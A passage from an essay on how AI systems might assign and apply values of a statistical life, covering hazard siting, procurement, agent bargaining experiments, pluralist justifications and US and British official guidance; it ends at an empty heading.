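Whether a system acts on the values it assigns to human lives depends on where those values come from. A weight in a car's planning software affects how the car drives, but preferences that researchers infer from a language model's answers may have no such effect on what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether such preferences motivate models in realistic work, including essays, translations and incident reports, which a panel of other models judged blind for quality. They concluded that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. An attempt to exploit a model's reported exchange rate between lives of different nationalities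 might therefore fail, because the model might not act on that rate.

### Putting hazards where lives count for less

The broker's reasoning appears almost word for word in *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), which circulated at the World Bank when Summers was its chief economist. The memo measures the harm from pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death, and concludes that harmful pollution should go to the country with the lowest wages. EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers’ Principle* (2013) reports that the economist Joan Martinez-Alier summarised this logic as "the poor sell cheap".

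According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Lant Pritchett, a young economist, wrote the memo and Summers signed it. Pritchett says that the passage was an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a draft report, and that someone removed the context before leaking it. Summers took responsibility and later called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

Software could apply the same logic without irony. A company might ask an AI system to find the cheapest site for a chemical plant, counting deaths as a cost. If the system scaled the value of a life with average income, the figures calculated earlier would put a death at $14.0 million in the United States and $1.75 million in India. Other costs being equal, the system would choose the Indian site as long as it caused fewer than eight times as many deaths as the American one. This requires no broker, and the company isn't exploited,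 because it gets the low-cost site it asked for.

Hazards sometimes move in this way. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, examines the recycling of car batteries, which releases lead. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on airborne lead from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Lead levels near the affected American plants fell by about 44%. Between early 2009 and the end of 2014, American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled.

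Babies born near Mexican recycling plants were then more likely to be underweight. Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a plant with those living two to four miles away. They estimate that the American change raised the share of underweight babies near the plants by 2.0 percentage points, from 9.5%. Among mothers who used health ministry hospitals, who tend to be poorer, the increase was 4.8 points, from 12.8%. They found no statistically significant effect among mothers at other hospitals.

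This fits the broker example fairly well. The risk could be moved, each country's limit covered only its own air, and the families near the Mexican plants had no say in the American decision. But a limit ten times looser doesn't mean Mexico valued a life at a tenth of the American figure, and the study measured birthweight, not deaths. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the few comparable studies found little evidence of dirty industries moving to poorer countries. Batteries may be unusual because they are easy to ship and the American limit changed so much.

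The case involved no AI, and there appears to be no documented case of an AI system choosing where to put a deadly hazard by comparing values of life.

### Choosing a jurisdiction

Driverless cars are easy to move between jurisdictions. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permits California required. California revoked the cars' registrations, and within days Uber trucked them to Arizona with the support of Arizona's governor, as CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) reported. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

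The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the car's safety operator looking at her phone. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

This is the closest documented case to one that combines AI, a choice of jurisdiction and a death, but it falls well short of showing that anyone exploited a difference in the value of life. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had operations in Arizona and might have planned to test there anyway. California had asked Uber to get a permit, not to spend a particular sum per life saved, and Uber had argued that it needed no permit because a person sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's findings do suggest that a company can end up with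 less supervision by changing states, and that people on the roads there bear the consequences.

Companies still have a wide choice of rules. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that American regulators are considering dropping the steering wheel requirement for fully driverless cars, while China prepares a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving. The American proposal does not necessarily imply a lower value of life, since a steering wheel is of little use in a driverless car. A better sign would be how much each country requires a company to spend to prevent one more death, which cannot be inferred from permits or steering wheel rules.

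### Insurance and procurement

Insurance usually changes who pays for a death without changing the risk of one, but underpriced insurance can raise that risk. Suppose a company would owe $5 million in damages for each death it causes, and can prevent a death for $3 million. Without insurance, prevention is cheaper. If an insurer's software sets the premium at only $1 million per expected death, the company saves $2 million by dropping the precaution and buying cover. One more person dies, and the insurer loses $4 million on average.

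That is exploitation of the insurer by the definition above, because the insurer meant its premiums to cover its claims. An insurer that compares premiums with claims would correct the mistake quickly for road accidents, because they are frequent. For rare industrial disasters, the correction might take decades, and the software could keep selling cheap cover in the meantime.

In procurement, the danger is that a seller learns the highest price a system will approve. Suppose a government's road department uses software that approves any device costing less than $14 million per death prevented, while its hospital department stops at $1 million. A company makes a device that both could use and that costs $800,000 per death prevented. It might charge the hospitals $900,000 and the road department $13 million. The road department's software would record a good purchase at either price, but at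 the higher one the government would pay over $12 million more than necessary per death prevented.

Rival suppliers, or a purchasing office that saw both contracts, would normally bring the higher price down, so the overcharge lasts only if the seller has little competition and the departments don't talk to each other. Using the same value of life in both departments would not prevent overcharging. If both would pay up to $14 million, the company could try to charge each of them $13 million.

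### When agents bargain with agents

If AI agents negotiate such purchases, the people they represent may overpay without noticing. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025, when agents built on Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold real household items for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget, and no human intervened during the bargaining. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

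Anthropic also ran versions in which each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which were substantial differences given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer. Yet people rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these versions, 11 preferred their results from Haiku.

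The sellers and buyers in this market traded because they valued the goods differently, and the disadvantage came from weaker bargaining. A Haiku user who sold the bicycle for $38 may have preferred the money to the bicycle, so the user gained less than they could have but was not necessarily exploited in the strict sense. For safety purchases, the more worrying result is that people didn't notice the disadvantage, because the broker's profit also depends on nobody comparing the accounts.

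Simulated markets also produce losses that giving an agent the right value of life would not prevent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents negotiate over consumer goods and found that users with less capable agents lose significant sums to those with more capable ones. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), people lose out because their agents make mistakes rather than because the agents have interests of their own.

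*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) comes closer to safety decisions because its sellers are experts who know more than their customers, as doctors and engineers do. It compares AI agents with people from an earlier experiment with the same rules. The agents traded more often than people did, but with fewer sellers. In some versions, AI customers kept returning to the experts even though they earned less on average than they would have outside the market, whereas people would probably have left.

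None of these experiments involved a risk to anyone's life. They suggest that agents can lose money without their principals noticing, but they don't show that an agent would accept too little in return for reduced safety.

### Shopping for a convenient value

Valuation shopping means choosing the assessor, system or wording whose implied value of life suits one's interest. Official figures already allow some of it. A safety measure that costs $12 million per death prevented is worth its cost at the US transport department's value of $14.2 million per life, but not at EPA's $11.8 million. A company that sells the safety equipment would cite the higher figure, a company that has to install it would cite the lower one, and both could truthfully say they had used a federal figure.

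AI makes it much cheaper to look for a convenient answer. Commissioning ten consultants takes months and leaves a trail of invoices, whereas someone can put the same question to ten models in an afternoon and delete nine of the answers. Suppose that only one assessment in ten favours the company. If the assessments are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65%,

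and with 22 attempts it rises to 90%. Answers from one model to similar questions are not independent, so rewording the question helps less than these figures suggest. Switching to a different model may help more.

Studies of other subjects suggest that the choice of model and wording can change a decision. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how several models weigh risk against return in investments. The models differed enough to recommend different portfolios, and they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when only the labels or positions changed. Reusens and colleagues found that how a user sets up the prompt can greatly change how much a model would pay for features of a trip, and that the randomness setting also affects the amounts. Neither study concerned lives or showed that anyone picks models or wordings to get a convenient result.

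Whether valuation shopping counts as exploitation depends on whom the assessment is for. A regulator that accepts a company's analysis may approve a plant that it would have rejected using its own value of life. The company then gains, and the regulator loses by its own standards. But if a company asks ten models how much of its own money to spend on safety and follows the lowest recommendation, it deceives nobody, except perhaps its shareholders. The people at risk may be worse off in both cases.

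Valuation shopping is possible even when every system is internally consistent. If ten models each applied a different but constant value of life, a company could still choose the model with the lowest. Making each model more consistent would stop people from rewording a question to get the value they want, but they could still switch vendors.

### Vendors that favour their customers

A vendor can also compete by building values that suit its customers into its product. If a car's software valued an occupant's life at $14 million and a pedestrian's at $1 million, the car would shift risk from occupants to pedestrians whenever it could, accepting up to 14 expected pedestrian deaths to avoid one expected occupant death. The car's owner would gain at the expense of pedestrians, who are not customers of any vendor.

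Esposito and colleagues (2019) warned in Project Syndicate that carmakers might all advertise systems that put the driver's life above everything else, or that let drivers choose their own ethical settings. They compared the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

A made-up example with two carmakers of equal size shows how this could happen. Suppose a setting that favours occupants saves ten people a year in the cars that use it, but kills ten more people in the other company's cars and 20 more pedestrians and cyclists.

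| Who uses the setting | Change in deaths, company 1's cars | Change in deaths, company 2's cars | Change in deaths, pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company 1 only | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| Both companies | 0 | 0 | +40 |

Each company's customers are safer if their cars use the setting, whatever the other company does. But if both companies use it, nobody in a car is any safer and 40 more pedestrians and cyclists die. The car owners have gained nothing by their own standards, although no broker has made money from them.

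The temptation may be weaker in practice. In simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, a car that took everyone's risk into account was about as safe for its occupants as a selfish one. If that holds on real roads, the ten lives saved in the second row would fall towards zero, and a carmaker that favours its customers could offer them little extra safety. Damages for injured pedestrians also give carmakers a reason to protect people outside the car.

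But buyers can't see the weights in a car's software, so a carmaker could sell extra protection that makes almost no difference to the occupants and still puts pedestrians at greater risk. Esposito and colleagues predicted this but did not name a carmaker that had done it. They argued that companies have no right to design their own ethical frameworks for such decisions, and that an international body should set the standards.

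## Reasons to value lives differently

The complaints about wasted lives and exploitation both treat a gap between two values of life as a sign of trouble. Value pluralists, who hold that there are several distinct values with no single correct rate of exchange between them, defend many such gaps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Risks of death differ in ways that matter morally, for example in whether people chose to run them.
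2. Different bodies have authority over different risks, and each may decide how much these differences matter.
3. Two organisations can therefore apply different implied values of life without either making a mistake.

The conclusion is only that a difference need not be an error. To defend a particular difference, a pluralist also has to name the reason for it and show that the reason is strong enough to justify the difference.

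### How risks differ

A day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and about 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old American limit carry roughly the same risk of death, a little under 1 in a million. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) argue in *Pricing the Priceless* that the government should act first on the water, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic. They put construction second, because many people take such jobs under economic pressure and know little about the dangers, and skiing last.

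The figure in dispute is what a public body should pay to reduce a risk of death. It may reasonably be higher for arsenic in tap water than for skiing, even though a skier who dies loses as much as a water drinker who dies. A skier who wants more safety can buy it or stay at home, but someone with arsenic in the tap water mostly depends on the regulator.

Responsibility for preventing a death can also differ. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff discusses British railways, where probably less than 3% of the people who die are passengers in train accidents. About two thirds of the deaths are suicides, and trespassers are the next largest group. Wolff suspects that the industry unofficially spends more to prevent the death of a passenger, a worker or a child trespasser than that of an adult trespasser. Wolff thinks this may be right, because the industry has a special responsibility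 to the people it carries and employs, while adult trespassers share responsibility for their own safety.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, which is a reason to give their safety more weight. But a carmaker also has a special responsibility to its passengers, which is a reason to favour them. One way to reconcile these reasons is to say that the responsibility allows a carmaker to spend extra on protecting passengers, but not to protect them by moving the risk onto pedestrians.

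People also seem to have a stronger claim to protection from risks that others create. Wolff compares an asteroid with an imaginary new kind of nuclear power, each with a 1 in 250,000 chance per year of killing 1.5 billion people, or 6,000 expected deaths a year. At $2 million per death, preventing the asteroid strike would be worth $12 billion a year, but the American government was then spending $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects in space, or $650 per expected death. Hardly anyone would accept such low spending on the safety of the power stations, which somebody would have chosen to build and whose profits could pay for precautions.

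An absolute right not to be put at risk would rule out driving, so defenders of such a right usually say that it requires more spending on safety, but not unlimited spending. According to Wolff, British case law suggests that firms must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the official value of the deaths prevented, although it is disputed whether this test still applies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers, but sets a stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk.

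When miners are trapped underground, rescuers rarely ask what the rescue will cost. One could object that the people who will die on the roads next year are just as real, even if nobody knows their names. Wolff offers a reason to spend more on the miners that doesn't depend on knowing who they are. Someone might accept £1 for a 1 in 2 million risk of death but refuse £1 million for a 50% risk, which is a million times as large, and this hardly seems irrational. If the value of reducing a risk rises faster than the risk itself, saving a trapped miner justifies far more spending than preventing the same expected number of deaths spread over a million drivers.

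Fear is harder to assess. Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* describes a survey in which about 1,000 people guessed how many passengers died in British railway accidents each year. Their average guess was 99, but the true figure was about six. Britain had recently spent about £585 million on equipment to prevent collisions after trains pass red lights. The equipment cost between £5 million and £20 million per life saved, when the official value of a life was about £1 million. The same money might have saved ten times as many people on the roads.

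Wolff replies that this spending is irrational only if safety policy aims solely to reduce risk. Fear can harm people's lives more than the tiny risks they fear, so reducing it may be worth some money. Critics say the government should correct false fears with better information. Wolff doubts that this would work, because people trust hardly anyone who could inform them, and suggests that almost useless safety devices may be the cheapest way to calm the public. But measures that calm the public can also cause deaths. After four people died in a derailment at Hatfield in 2000, speed restrictions severely disrupted the rail network and many passengers drove instead. By one estimate, this led to as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

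### How much more people would pay

Cancer is the best-studied example of a feared death. HSE doubled its value of life for cancer in 2001, and the European Commission recommended multiplying the value by 1.5. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) reviews the surveys of what people would pay to avoid a fatal cancer. Some found that people would pay no more than to avoid a sudden death on the road, while others found that they would pay up to three times as much. *All cancers are not created equal* lists three studies that found a premium for cancer and three that did not.

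The delay before a cancer appears may explain some of the disagreement. McDonald and colleagues propose the formula

*C* / *R* = (1 + *x*) / (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>,

where *C* is the value of preventing a cancer death *T* years from now, *R* the value of preventing a road death today, *x* the premium for illness and dread, and *r* the discount rate. In one American survey, *C*/*R* was 3 with a delay of five years and 1.5 with a delay of 25. Since another 20 years halve the ratio, *r* is about 3.5%. The full premium, 1 + *x*, is then about 3.6 (ignoring the time between the first symptoms and death). With these numbers, people would pay no more today to avoid a cancer 37 years away than to avoid a sudden road death.

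McDonald and colleagues' own survey found that the illness before death accounts for most of the premium. This weakens the case for a higher value of life, because an analyst can count the illness as a separate harm. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), which draws on more than 4,000 VSL estimates from 49 countries, recommends doing that. In *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of the report, cancer raises the VSL by roughly $2 million, compared with an average VSL of $7.1 million in OECD countries. No other type of risk had a robust effect. But the chapter also cites a review of Chinese surveys that recommends a VSL almost seven times as high for health risks as for transport risks.

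| Comparison | Higher figure ÷ lower figure |
|---|---|
| Cancer and road deaths, surveys | 1 to 3 |
| Health and transport risks, Chinese surveys | 7 |
| Toxic substances and accidents, cost per death prevented after a rough correction for delay and age | 4 to 10 |
| British rail equipment and the official value of life | 5 to 20 |
| Cancer from pesticides, EPA's implied values for workers and consumers | about 500 |
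| Costs per life saved that American agencies accepted | more than 1,000 |

Several reasons can apply to the same risk, and their effects might multiply. A cancer premium of two or three, combined with a similar premium for lack of consent, could account for most of the gap between toxic substances and accidents. But six reasons, each accounting for a factor of three, would together explain a factor of only 729. The largest gaps must come mainly from something else, such as doubtful risk estimates, legal constraints or treating costs per life saved as values of life. Even a small gap may lack a good reason. EPA's implied values for asbestos and air pollution differ by a factor of only about three, but both concern cancer, so dread cannot explain the difference.

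A pluralist could answer that surveys like these are the wrong test, since they measure what people would pay for their own safety, not what people think they owe one another. Finkel and Johnson (2018), in *The Limits of Self-Interest*, came closer to measuring the latter. They asked 744 Americans to judge large regulatory programmes, such as one that costs $1 billion or saves 1,000 lives. The average implied value was between $5.5 million and $31.5 million per life, depending on how the researchers treated extreme answers. The top of that range is about three and a half times the $9 million that agencies were using. So people may value lives more highly when they answer as citizens, but not a thousand times more highly.

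### One figure for everyone

Rich people will pay more than poor people to reduce a risk, but American agencies use the same VSL for both. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) asks whether using the same VSL helps the poor. In his examples, the average VSL is $1 million among poor people and $20 million among wealthy people, and the government uses $10 million for everyone.

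If the government pays to protect a poor community, valuing every life at the same figure almost certainly helps the residents. They would pay only $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but the government will spend up to $100 on their behalf. If the government instead requires safer cars and buyers pay the whole cost, the same figure harms poor buyers, who may have to spend $100 on something worth $10 to them.

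Whether an air pollution rule helps poor people depends on their share of its costs and benefits. In one of Sunstein's examples, they bear 49% of an $800 million cost and receive 2% of $1 billion in benefits, so they pay $392 million for $20 million in benefits. In another, they bear 51% of a $100 million cost and receive 98% of $2 billion in benefits, so they pay $51 million for $1.96 billion in benefits. They would gain even if those benefits were worth only a tenth as much to them. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that, because the VSL depends on income, analysts must also examine how benefits and costs fall on different groups.

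Sunstein's reasoning implies fairly clearly that driving software should not place a lower value on life in poor districts. A pedestrian there pays nothing when a car slows down, so a lower value would take away protection and give the pedestrian nothing in return. The case for a lower value is stronger for equipment that protects only the car's occupants, if they pay for it.

Respect for people as equals is a separate argument for a single figure. In Porchlight's *All Lives Are Precious—But Not Priceless*, the statistician Howard Steven Friedman recalls that the fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 paid families between $250,000 and more than $7 million, mostly according to lost income. Its administrator later concluded that all the lives should have counted the same, and when he ran a similar fund in Boston, he paid equal sums to the families of those who died. Compensation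 after a death is different from paying to reduce a risk, but his change of mind suggests that unequal figures are hard to defend to the people they affect.

Valuing lives differently by age affects people more evenly, because nearly everyone hopes to reach old age. The case for counting life-years is that a 20-year-old has about 58 years to lose and an 85-year-old about six. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) shows that a value of a statistical life based only on remaining life expectancy would fall from about $23.6 million at birth to $3.6 million at 75 and $1.9 million at 85. The values implied by workers' choice of jobs instead rise from $6.1 million at 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then fall to $9.4 million at 62.

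The choice of method can change policy. The OECD cites a study of American deaths from COVID-19 in which the average value per death was $10.6 million using the same value for everyone, $4.5 million using life-years lost, and $8.3 million using a value that peaks in middle age. Conclusions about social distancing depended on the method used.

In 2003, EPA tested a 37% discount on the value of life for people over 65, who made up about three quarters of those whose deaths its plan would prevent. An outcry made the agency drop the discount. The outcry is a good reason for officials not to apply one in the public's name, but it doesn't prove that every measure based on years of life is wrong. In its 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases, EPA itself multiplied a fixed sum by remaining years of life. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this values a newborn's life at $24.8 million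 and an 80-year-old's at $2.8 million.

In the same year, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the VSL for children, which would also discount adults relative to children. The evidence for valuing children more highly is mixed. In one French survey, parents valued their child's safety at 2.6 times their own and the safety of other adults in the household at 2.5 times, which suggests concern for one's family more than a special value for children. Kniesner and Viscusi favour using one VSL for all ages in most cases, but counting life-years where a measure extends life only briefly, such as a drug for the terminally ill. The OECD advises against any adjustment for age.

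### Whether lives can have a price

Some critics object to putting any monetary value on life. Heinzerling and Ackerman ask why, if life is too sacred to sell, people may accept money for a small risk of losing it. If a life has infinite value, a millionth of that value is also infinite. But this argument would rule out skiing for pleasure as well as taking risks for money. Wolff points out that nobody seriously proposes a speed limit of 10 miles an hour, though it would prevent nearly all road deaths.

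Their stronger argument is that buying differs from voting. They cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness area but would have skied there if someone had built it. What the students would pay for a lift ticket is weak evidence of what they think the law should protect. Estimates of the VSL rely on private choices of this kind, even though people can only have clean air collectively.

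Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a commodity but respect a person, and a price expresses only the attitude appropriate to commodities. Anderson also doubts that wages show what workers think their lives are worth, since a parent may take a dangerous job out of duty to their family. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), holds that each kind of social good has its own principle of distribution. Medical care, for instance, should go to those who need it, and money should not be able to buy everything. If Walzer is right, a hospital and a car showroom have no reason to put the same value on a life.

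The standard reply to those who refuse to name a figure is that their decisions imply one anyway. Sunstein argues that officials who choose how strict a rule should be have already put a value on the risk, if only implicitly, so they can only decide which value to use. The OECD adds that the values implied by policy decisions can vary considerably from case to case, and that explicit values are more consistent and transparent.

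This reply is correct about the consequences of a decision but can mislead about the reasons for it. A council that rejects a crash barrier may never have compared lives with money, and someone who can't rank two options may still have to choose one. But software that minimises a weighted sum of risk and delay can't run until a person or a training process has set the weights. Walzer's view can still affect what goes into the sum. For example, it would keep a patient's wealth out of a hospital's alarm system, whatever value of life the system used.

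### Who may choose the figure

Even if consent, responsibility and fear justify some differences, someone has to decide how large those differences should be. Pluralists usually leave this to whichever body is responsible for the risk. But the boundaries between such bodies are often accidents of history, and a death is no less important because a different body handles it. HSE's approach, for example, began with nuclear power stations and also covers railways and the location of airports but, "for some reason" as Wolff says, not roads.

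Authority justifies a figure in that the people affected can find out what it is, demand reasons for it and get it changed, but it doesn't show that the figure is right. People have challenged poor figures this way. In 1985 an EPA official had to admit to Congress that the agency's figure of $1 million per life was essentially arbitrary, and in 2003 protests ended the discount applied to older people's lives.

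A figure that a language model learned from its training data lacks this justification. Nobody chose it or gave reasons for it, and the people it affects have no official to question. It may also come from a calculation made for a different purpose. The Office of Health Economics warns in *Two numbers, one decision* that the social cost of carbon and the VSL can give values that differ tenfold for the same deaths, because analysts built them for different uses. A model trained on text about both may confuse them.

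Learning from the decisions of accountable officials is a doubtful justification for the values an AI system places on lives. A model would learn a value of $49 million per cancer case from EPA's asbestos bans, but the officials never adopted that figure, and a court overturned the bans.

Human analysts borrow figures carelessly too. In its original analysis of arsenic in drinking water, EPA used the value of a case of chronic bronchitis for a case of non-fatal bladder cancer. According to Heinzerling and Ackerman, EPA's only explanation was that someone had done so before and nothing better was available. But EPA recorded the substitution in its analysis, which allowed them to criticise it.

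A value of life that an AI system has absorbed can become justified later if an accountable body measures it, considers the alternatives and adopts it. A company has less authority to do this than a government. It may decide how much of its own money to spend, but it has no comparable authority over the risks it imposes on strangers.

### Diversity and shared mistakes

Another defence of different values is that, if nobody knows the correct value of life, variety protects against everyone making the same mistake. This defence does not depend on any of the values being right.

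Having hospitals choose their models separately gives only limited protection. Suppose that each of ten hospitals has a 10% chance of setting its alarm threshold dangerously high. On average, one hospital gets it wrong. If all ten rely on one model that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is the same, but either all ten fail or none do. Separate choices by themselves therefore spread the mistakes out without reducing their expected number. That helps if ten failures at once would do more than ten times the harm of one, or if the hospitals compare results and any outlier learns from the others.

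Buying from different vendors may also provide less variety than it seems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 106 language models, each given 150,000 queries, with the values of about 95,000 people in an international survey. The advanced models clustered much more closely than people do, and the closed commercial ones were closest together, outside the range of any country. This fits the finding that models' utilities converge as they become more capable. However, both results concern values in general, and models from different vendors put very different prices on an hour of a person's time. An organisation that wants a second opinion on the value of life would have to check that its two models disagree for reasons other than chance.

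### Three cases

**Two countries' vehicles.** The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) advises countries to use their own value of a statistical life (VSL), scaled by income, although a group such as the European Union may use one figure for a common policy. The OECD estimates $8.4 million for the EU, so a country with half the EU's average income would use about $4.2 million.

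A lower value of life in a poorer country need not change how a car drives there. At a junction the car trades risk against time, and an hour is also worth less money in a poorer country. If an hour is worth $20 in the average country and $10 in the poorer one, the car accepts 420,000 hours of delay per death prevented in both. For richer countries, the OECD suggests also testing an elasticity of 0.5, which means a weaker link between income and the value of life. The poorer country's value of life would then be $5.9 million, and its cars would drive more cautiously, accepting about 590,000 hours of delay per death prevented.

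The gap matters more for equipment sold at a world price. A $500 sensor that prevents one death for every 10,000 cars costs $5 million per death prevented, so it is worth fitting if a life is valued at $8.4 million but not at $4.2 million. The pluralist defence is strong if the people of each country both pay for the sensor and benefit from it, and if their government chose the figure. It is weaker if pedestrians bear most of the risk, and it hardly works at all if the carmaker picked the lower figure to save money.

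One hospital's alarm has a cut-off of a 5% risk of death and another's has a cut-off of 0.5%. Given the earlier costs, these imply values of $100,000 and $1 million per life. Patients at both hospitals face the same illnesses and have the same degree of choice about them, so neither dread nor consent can explain the difference. If anything, Wolff's argument about large risks would justify a higher value at the first hospital than on the roads, because a patient with a 5% risk of death has a stronger claim than a road user with a tiny one. Yet $100,000 is far below any official value for road deaths.

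Separate budgets are a better justification for the hospitals' different cut-offs, as long as each hospital has its own board and the first board chose its cut-off to match the staff it had, rather than keeping the vendor's default.

A transport department and an environment department might use the same language model. If each supplies its own value of life, any complaint about different answers should go to the departments. If neither supplies one, and the model's value changes because one department asked for a memo and the other for a table, pluralism doesn't justify the difference, because nobody with authority chose it and the risks don't explain it.

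A model can also be too consistent. Suppose a developer trains it on EPA's decisions about asbestos and air pollution, which imply values of $49 million and $15 million per cancer case, and the model learns a single value of $30 million. It would then treat the two risks alike, even though Congress wrote separate laws for them and no official chose $30 million for either.

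## Common figures, disclosure and audits

If AI systems used an official value of life, someone with authority would at least have chosen it. A common figure would narrow the differences between organisations, but only where their systems take such a figure as an input. Governments could also require developers to publish the values their systems imply, or have outsiders test the systems. These measures can show which differences remain, but do not remove them.

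### Guidance from the US budget office

The American government's general rules for valuing lives are in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2003 version tells agencies to express benefits in money whenever possible and to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. Agencies may choose their own VSL but should not adjust it for age. If they use different methods for different regulations, they should disclose this and explain why.

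The discount rate can matter more than the VSL. With the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth $5.9 million today at a 3% discount rate and $1.9 million at 7%. That is a threefold difference, whereas the main agencies' VSLs differ by about a fifth.

OMB revised the Circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, at which the same death is worth $7.8 million. The revision also let agencies give more weight to benefits for poorer people. Under the recommended formula, a dollar of benefit to someone on half the reference income would count as about $2.64. Because these weights were optional, two agencies with the same VSL could have reported different weighted totals for the same rule, though both would also have had to show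 unweighted totals.

OMB did not set a single VSL in the revision either. It cut much of the draft's discussion of how to value lives because the research was unsettled and a summary would have been of limited use to agencies. In the final text, it noted only that agencies typically used values between $10 million and $12 million.

The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. In early 2025, an executive order (White House, 2025) required the budget director to revoke it, and the 2003 version returned in February. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal spending programmes. An agency that proposed a rule in 2024 and finished it in 2025 may therefore have had to follow two sets of instructions.

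Choosing one figure for every agency would also mean choosing which evidence to rely on. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi writes that the transport department is the only agency he knows of that relies entirely on wage studies using a national census of fatal workplace injuries. He warns that studies using older risk data may overstate the VSL by 70% to 80%. EPA's 26 studies all predate the census, which began in 1992. If EPA's whole figure is too high by that much, it should be between $6.6 million and $6.9 million instead of $11.8 million, and it is close to the other agencies' figures partly by chance.

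Guidance also has limited force. Robinson (2025) observes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that agencies often ignore parts of the Circular. The analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some contain no numbers for benefits. Robinson finds it unclear how much of this comes from missing data, lack of time, or fear of undermining a policy the administration wants.

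In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone. A common VSL would not have prevented this, because EPA already had a figure and chose not to apply it. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that the decision departs from EPA's and OMB's guidelines.

### The British Green Book

Britain comes closer to having common figures. Departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they plan significant public spending. It directs them to shared values for a prevented death, a life-year and a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), and warns that leaving deaths out of an appraisal would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The values don't apply to emergencies or rescues, so a government can spend more than these amounts per life to rescue trapped miners without breaking its own rules.

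Even so, the government uses two values for a QALY. An example in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) shows how much this can matter. In 2024 the health department valued the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, using £70,000 per QALY. At £30,000, then the top of NICE's normal range for medicines, they would have been valued at about £179 million.

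The planned rise in NICE's range will narrow this gap a little. NICE (2025) evaluates around 70 medicines or uses of medicines a year, and expects the rise to lead it to recommend three to five more of them. Raising the limits by a sixth to a quarter would therefore change about 4% to 7% of decisions. This fits Graham and Vaupel's finding that the choice of value seldom changes a yes-or-no decision.

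Another paper, *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements*, proposes deriving the values of a life, a life-year and a QALY from the same information about people's preferences. Departments that use different units could then make consistent decisions. The method would not close the gap between the Treasury's and NICE's figures, which has more to do with the health service's budget.

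The Treasury does not intend its figures to settle every decision. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the Green Book does not endorse a minimum ratio of benefits to costs, and a project with a ratio below one is not automatically poor value. Suppose a road scheme costs £4 million per death prevented and also reconnects an isolated village, a benefit nobody can price. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the scheme's ratio is only 0.5, but ministers might reasonably approve it.

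### Different laws, the same figure

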